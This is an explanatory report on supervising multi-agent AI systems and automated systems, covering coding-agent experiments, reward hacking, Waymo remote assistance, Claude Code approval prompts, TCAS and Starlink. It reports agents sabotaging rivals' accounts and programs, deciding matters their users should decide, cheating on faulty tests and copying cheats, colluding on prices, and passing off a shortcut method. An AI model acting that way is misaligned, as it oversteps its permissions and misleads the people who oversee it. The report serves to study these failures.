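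| Arrangement | Jobs that change the same code | Jobs that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both jobs | 62% | 86% |
| A coordinating agent gives each job to a separate agent | 58% | 77% |
| The second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Each knows that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
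| They can exchange messages and know each other's job | 56% | 83% |

Missing information explains most of the gap between two agents and one. Agents that knew each other's job did almost as well as a single agent, partly because one of the two sometimes did both jobs. Agents that could exchange messages but didn't know each other's job did little better than agents with no contact, although they could have asked what the other's job was.

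Communication failed mainly because of timing. When the jobs changed the same code, 88% of conversations dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first change. Even a timely warning may not help. In one example from *CooperBench* (2026), an agent warned its partner not to add a certain section, but the partner added it anyway, and the merged program kept the partner's faulty version.

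Taking turns solved much of the problem with almost no extra overhead, but with 100 agents, 99 would be waiting at any time. A coordinating agent avoids the queue, though someone must first collect all the requests. Mediratta's team chose pairs that were bound to clash, so the 16% does not measure how often parallel agents fail in ordinary work.

Agents can also ignore a decisive fact even when they talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts all four had in common pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with every fact nearly always chose correctly. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

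### Incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

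Agents can stop the sabotage by communicating better, but they cannot learn from each other which language their owners would prefer. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up the job their users had given them. This was orderly, but the agents made a decision that their users should have made. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which is better when somebody is available.

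### When a coordinator helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In independent groups, the agents had no contact and a program combined their results. In decentralised groups, the agents debated one another, and in centralised groups, a coordinator divided the work and checked it. Hybrid groups had both a coordinator and direct contact between agents. Every arrangement had the same computing budget.

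Groups of agents did better when the task could be divided. In financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one example, a coordinator assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work. Groups also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks.

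Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in groups with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Final results differed much less. On average, single agents failed 53% of tasks, groups with a coordinator 54% and independent groups 63%.

Decentralised groups had a 52% failure rate, so a central coordinator was not essential. The independent groups may have done poorly mainly because the program combined their work without comparing their answers or taking a vote. Checking also added reasoning turns, and centralised groups needed almost four times as many as a single agent.

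### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour that is rare in single agents can also spread through groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

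When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

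Examples had an even stronger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was often enough. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

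Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code and the verdict still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters. The cheat also shows agents a way past the faulty test, which would explain why they copy it even after a rejection. If the second explanation is right, operators should hide rejected code from other agents, but Vaid has not tested this.

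Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Handing the new problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes removed most of the effect, with rates of 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread from a planted agent.

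Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning the team early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Two warnings worked better than one. Among 80 agents that saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but cheating can also start and spread on its own. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, complained and boycotted the task. According to Vaid, these agents had no tools to stop the spread.

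### Buying and selling through agents

Agents in a market represent people with different interests. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged their agents, received offers and paid for one. The order had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

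When the agents received the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered the gain further. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, so a business could gain more from a fast reply than from a better offer.

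Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by their agents rather than conflicting goals. The agents lacked information about prices and services, but they could have asked more businesses and waited for other offers. Bansal's team suggests that people keep control of high-stakes purchases. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that more information can help agents identify better deals without improving the deals they make.

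Fixed procedures can make up for some of this weakness. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents find partners in settings such as job markets and school admissions. In some markets the agents negotiated freely, while in others they submitted ranked preferences and a central procedure made the matches. The central procedures generally produced more efficient matches. These matches were also generally more stable, meaning that participants had less reason to leave their partners for each other. The procedures left the agents less to work out, as did the traffic rules and small message languages for robots.

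Agents can also coordinate too well. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market as competing sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. A supervisor who approved one seller's prices at a time might not notice the coordination.

### Which supervision agents can replace

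A coordinating agent can do part of a supervisor's work, such as dividing jobs, setting their order and combining the results. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, such an agent raised the success rate from 16% to 58% on jobs that changed the same code, with no person directing the work. However, a coordinator cannot settle what people want when their requests are incompatible, as with the three agents rewriting the server.

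Agents are less reliable as checks on one another when they make the same mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of three agents misses 10% of errors. All three together would miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if the second and third copied the first. Agents can also make the same choice without copying. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents using the same model gave their separate branches of a program the same name.

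Some checks are still useful when agents share a model. Vaid's AI reviewer used the same model as the programmers and still rejected nearly every cheat. Its task was to judge the code, not to get its own code accepted. An operator could therefore use such a reviewer as a filter, but should not count agreement among several teammates as several independent approvals.

Human mistakes, such as the wrong answers that reviewers accepted in the Magentic-UI studies, also do more harm when agents share records. If agents can see which answers a person has accepted, they may copy the wrong ones. A supervisor with little time may therefore do more good by checking work before it enters the shared record than by sampling it afterwards. Vaid similarly recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

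### From laboratory groups to deployed ones

These experiments cannot show how often the same failures occur in deployed groups of agents. All of Vaid's main tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Microsoft's simulated businesses could not build or lose a reputation. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than the agents in its tests, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

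In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reviews three real incidents and concludes that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to groups. These incidents suggest that the problem also occurs outside laboratories.

Results tied to particular models age quickly. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues could test it on two of their six sets of tasks. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents left most of their changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files, while the newer Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents to cooperate instead of relying on prompts,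 which could make results from today's groups outdated.

Findings about how agents are organized may hold longer than the percentages. Mediratta and colleagues found that a single agent with both requests outperformed two unaware agents in all seven combinations of model and software they tested. Newer models do not always behave better. When the record contained no accepted cheats, 44% of Vaid's GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 9% of those using the much older GPT-4.1. An operator who replaces the model therefore needs to test the whole group again, even if the new model does better alone.

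## Records of deployed systems with people on call

Driverless taxis and programming agents already work at large scale with people on call. The taxis send questions to remote staff, and the programming agents ask their users for permission. Their records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but the companies that run them choose most of what the public sees.

### What Waymo's remote assistants do

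Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars but do not drive them. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an assistant a question and can use or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that no assistant continuously monitors a car. In effect, a person is in the loop only for the questions the software sends. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services.

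As of 17 February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, although some are always parked or charging.

The same cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, remote help could average at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. Operators in earlier studies performed worse above 70% utilisation, and at that level the limit would be 1.2 minutes. These rough limits do not show whether most rides need a few seconds of help or a few rides need a lot.

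### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares the replies. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the cars run unaided or whether they are improving. May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so the numbers could mislead. This is a good reason to adopt a common definition, but it only weakly supports publishing nothing.

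The companies were more open about network delays, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

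For a car stopped and waiting for advice, a quarter of a second matters much less than the time in the queue. Markey had also asked about that time, from the car's request until a person starts to deal with it, but the published delays cover only the transmission.

Qualifications also differed. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* places them in the Philippines. The other companies employ only people with American licences, except for a few Motional employees who cannot get one because of a disability.

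Aurora's driverless trucks default to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. These shifts are far longer than the sessions in most experiments on supervision.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally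 during the same stop.

Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so a missing licence is unlikely, but an outdated picture remains possible.

The power to reject advice protects the public only when the car has better information than the person. This car requested help because it could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A designer could weight the two possible mistakes differently, since waiting behind a bus with no active signals delays the car by a minute or so, while passing one with active signals could kill a child. The car could therefore stay stopped unless its own sensors also indicate that the signals are off.

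### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced this check early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

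Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above usual and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

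Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total during these stops. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as a congested merge or another driver's erratic behaviour. But even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four such signals for each stop. The fleet blocked streets even though most crossings went well.

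The city's records show that the waiting held up public transport and emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire.

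Emergency dispatchers also had to queue during the December failure. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline brought no effective response.

SFMTA believes its count is too low because staff put their core duties ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The figures are good evidence of particular delays, but not of how much of the evening's gridlock the cars caused.

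Waymo has still not publicly disclosed how long the cars waited for answers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company told the commission in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

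### How single cars became a jam

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, which is a different cause from the one Waymo gave. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues there that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required one. He concludes that less human involvement would be safer.

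Waymo reports a surge of requests to its staff, which a general loss of contact would have prevented from arriving. A backlog also more easily explains why nearly all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves. Some cars may well have lost their connection, though.

A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation either. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create delays that cause further delays. Smith labelled this speculation and wrote it before Waymo had explained the outage. For example, if one car is waiting at a junction with two more stopped behind it, staff might answer one of the rear cars first. That car can't use the answer until the front car moves, and by then the answer may be out of date, so the car has to ask again.

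A system that treats each car as independent would log the first answer to the rear car as a handled request. It would not show that the street was still blocked or that one particular answer would have freed all three cars. To find such a jam, staff need to see where the waiting cars are relative to one another.

The blackout also shows that stopping is not always a safe default. Hundreds of cars pausing at dark junctions can block traffic across a district, though a single one is only a nuisance. On the industry's scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without relying on a person. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably lose that classification.

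### Fewer questions instead of more staff

Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars send fewer requests for help. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director said at the March hearing that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This works like a group command, since one decision about the region replaces hundreds about single junctions.

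The new rule's effect on street safety depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait. If they nearly always approved, the check mostly added delay, but if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of a bus, the rule removes that protection when junctions are most chaotic. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the share of requests that assistants refused.

Others want more people on call. Missy Cummings, whose fan-out research added waiting time to the formula, said the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing, called for a workforce that can expand in an emergency. The Voice of San Francisco quotes him contrasting the 50 minutes dispatchers had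 waited with a legal requirement of 30 seconds.

Backup staff would help with surprises that no rule covers, but many would be needed. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 assistants would have had about 12 cars each, and no one would have been left to help cars in other cities. If an earthquake destroyed the mobile network, neither extra staff nor a message marking the region could reach the cars. The cars would need a default that gets them out of traffic without help, as Aurora says its trucks have.

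The remedy for dark traffic signals also does not help on other crowded nights. After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, the mayor asked California's transportation secretary that month for stricter rules covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

A company's announcement that it has fixed a fault is weak evidence that the fix works. Waymo said it had finished updating how its cars behave around school buses in November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the recorded violations happened after that, and the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and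 had received no citations since March 2026. A comparable test for blackouts would need the number, place and length of stops in the next outage. SFMTA has asked the state to make this information public.

### How programmers supervise an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval and still interrupt the agent at any time.

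Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

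Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

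The agent also starts some of the supervision by stopping to ask people for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

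The data are also limited to one provider, and the findings on experience to a single product used mostly for programming, where tests can catch many errors. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls instead of having people read them. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that it covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within those few months was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. New users also began with manual approval switched on, so some of the later change may simply reflect people finding the setting they preferred.

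### What approval prompts catch

A newer report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), suggests that the prompts these users switched off had given them very little protection. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

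Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the fear that people stop reading when they get many requests. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had assigned the number of earlier prompts at random, since testers who clicked quickly may have seen more of them.

Anthropic used the same commands to test auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The program blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People had caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human check would have helped very little in this test.

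Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing auto mode as the new default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy their own projects. Real users might be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the program. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

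Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have done different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

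### Wrong methods behind plausible results

Approvals and interruptions don't reveal mistakes that nobody notices. Passi and Singh (2026) looked for such mistakes in a computational biology laboratory where researchers tested agents such as Claude Code on ordinary scientific tasks. Their report, *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, describes three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it during the task, and steering it beforehand.

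In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with another set of flies.

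Such an audit can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

A researcher named Ryo relied on simple graphs for monitoring. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on the graph should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong before the agent began to classify the movements. But this check misses errors in frame numbering. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbers can attach every label to the wrong frame, even though the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

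People steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it in advance. A short prompt left it to make its own assumptions, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. A detailed prompt made the run more expensive and could give the agent the method, in which case success was weak evidence of its ability. Someone who only wants the work done must likewise choose between checking the agent's assumptions afterwards and spelling out the method beforehand, which uses up some of the time that delegation should save.

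These are a few cases from one laboratory, and they don't show how often people miss errors. The team also examined most of the agents' work after each run, so Ryo's graphs show what a live monitor would need to look for more than how well live monitoring works. They are useful because they show how an error can pass a check on the final result. Passi and Singh argue that when companies make users responsible for such errors without giving them the time and tools to find the errors, users take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

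### Better-placed or fading attention

Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to experienced users no longer checking every step and instead intervening when it matters. Its later data give this explanation some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

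People therefore seem to give plans more thought than individual commands. But reviewing the plan carefully would not have caught the mistake of the agent that measured one fly, because its assigned goal was sound. The mistake was in the execution, where people make the fewest decisions, and the result looked right.

The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt and have less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat just because users stopped approving each action. Not every interruption catches an error. In about a third, users supplied missing information or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

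Longer turns also complicate the comparison. In the later study, a typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. Suppose experienced users' turns grew in the same proportion. Interrupting 5% of five-action turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of 12-action turns would mean 0.75. People could then interrupt a larger share of turns but interrupt less often per action.

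The testers' poor results suggest that attention fades, at least to repeated prompts. They do not show what happens when people turn the prompts off. Some people may then read the agent's work, and others may leave the room. The following measurements would help tell these cases apart.

| Measurement | If attention is better placed | If attention is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that the same users catch over several months | Serious errors caught as often or more often | Fewer caught, including serious ones |
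| Actions that users interrupt | Mostly risky or mistaken ones | Little relation to risk |
| Time from a mistake to the interruption | Short | Long, often after the damage |
| Serious errors found after the work is finished | No increase for tasks of equal difficulty | An increase |

Automatic approval rates alone will be even less informative from now on. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, so a user who never approves an action may just not have changed the setting. Large organisations were due to get the new default later. If Anthropic compared serious errors in both groups before and after each change, it could estimate the effect of removing approval prompts without relying on users who had chosen to remove them.

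## Deployed systems that coordinate without a person

People still make some decisions for driverless taxis and programming agents, but automated systems resolve many conflicts for airliners on a collision course, satellites in crowded orbits and delivery drones choosing routes. Designers first reduced each of these problems to a few measurable quantities and a few permitted moves, much as traffic rules and small message languages do for robots on a pavement.

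### How two airliners agree on who climbs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works on board an aircraft, independently of air traffic control. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats since 30 December 1993, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*. Regulators later required an international version worldwide.

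TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply. According to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS has a range of 14 nautical miles, handles up to 30 aircraft and recalculates every second. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives roughly the time until the aircraft would meet. Two jets flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they come into range 56 seconds before they would meet.

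The crew first hears a warning of nearby traffic. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with more time at high altitude.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over the data link between their transponders. The first unit to choose a direction sends its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. When both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because each address is unique, both units already have both addresses, and the aircraft only need to go in different directions.

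Suppose the advisories come 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, the crews take five seconds to react, and each aircraft then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. Each moves 750 feet in the remaining half minute, so they gain 1,500 feet of vertical separation if one climbs and the other descends, but none if both climb or both descend.

The machine chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot usually flies it. This reverses the arrangement in which an agent waits for a person's approval before acting. Nobody has to approve the advisory, but the pilot can still disobey it.

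### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet taking more than 40 schoolchildren to Spain collided with a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. The aircraft were at the same altitude, and a single controller at the Swiss company Skyguide was handling both.

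The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. In the BFU's transcript of the last minute, one of the Tupolev's crew said, "It says 'climb'", another replied, "He is guiding us down", and the first asked, "Descend?"

The controller repeated the order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. Eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.

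The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, but TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Either plan would have sent the aircraft to different heights, but each crew followed a different plan, so both aircraft descended. The controller could not see the TCAS advisories on the radar screen, and the Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" only in the last seconds.

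Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reported that the investigators blamed both the controller and the Tupolev's pilots. They also criticised Skyguide's training and safety management. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that another cause was ambiguity in the international rules on how pilots should react to TCAS, which had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

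The International Civil Aviation Organization then ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. TCAS takes priority because it recalculates every second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller's instruction reaches one crew at a time and takes seconds to speak.

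Crews have not always followed the rule. In June 2011, a Germanwings airliner and another aircraft came into conflict near Bern. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

Engineers have also changed TCAS to cope better with pilots who disobey. European specialists found weaknesses in the software that reverses an advisory when the other aircraft goes the wrong way, which led to a proposed revision in 2004 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The laboratory later tested version 7.1, which includes revised reversal software, in more than eight million simulated encounters based on real flight tracks, including some in which one pilot ignores the advice. Such simulations can test whether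 a reversal would separate the aircraft, but they don't measure how often real crews will disobey.

Version 7.1 also changed one of the system's few spoken instructions. Some pilots had responded the wrong way to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", so the new version announces "Level off, level off" instead, according to the FAA's booklet on the system.

### Satellites that move out of the way

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, has more than 9,000 satellites in low orbit. Ground systems send each satellite predictions of close approaches, and the satellite plans its own avoidance manoeuvres without an operator approving each one. The decision depends mainly on the estimated probability of a collision. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says its satellites move when that probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300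 times as high.

Using this threshold and some additional distance rules, Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, up from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to de Selding's *SpaceX*. The yearly total of over 355,000 was more than three times the 2024 figure, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

These manoeuvres are mostly precautions. If each of the 207,152 had been made to avoid a collision risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have caused about 0.06 collisions on average. Some risks were surely higher, but the number of manoeuvres still reflects SpaceX's caution and the growth of its fleet as well as the danger of collision.

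No person approves each manoeuvre, although the workload would be manageable. There were about 1,140 manoeuvres a day, so if each took ten minutes to review, eight people on duty at all times could keep up. Most close approaches also leave enough time for a review. But the reviewers would mostly be comparing a number with a threshold, which software does just as well. People contribute more by choosing the threshold and by dealing with operators whose satellites do not follow the same rules.

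### When the other satellite belongs to somebody else

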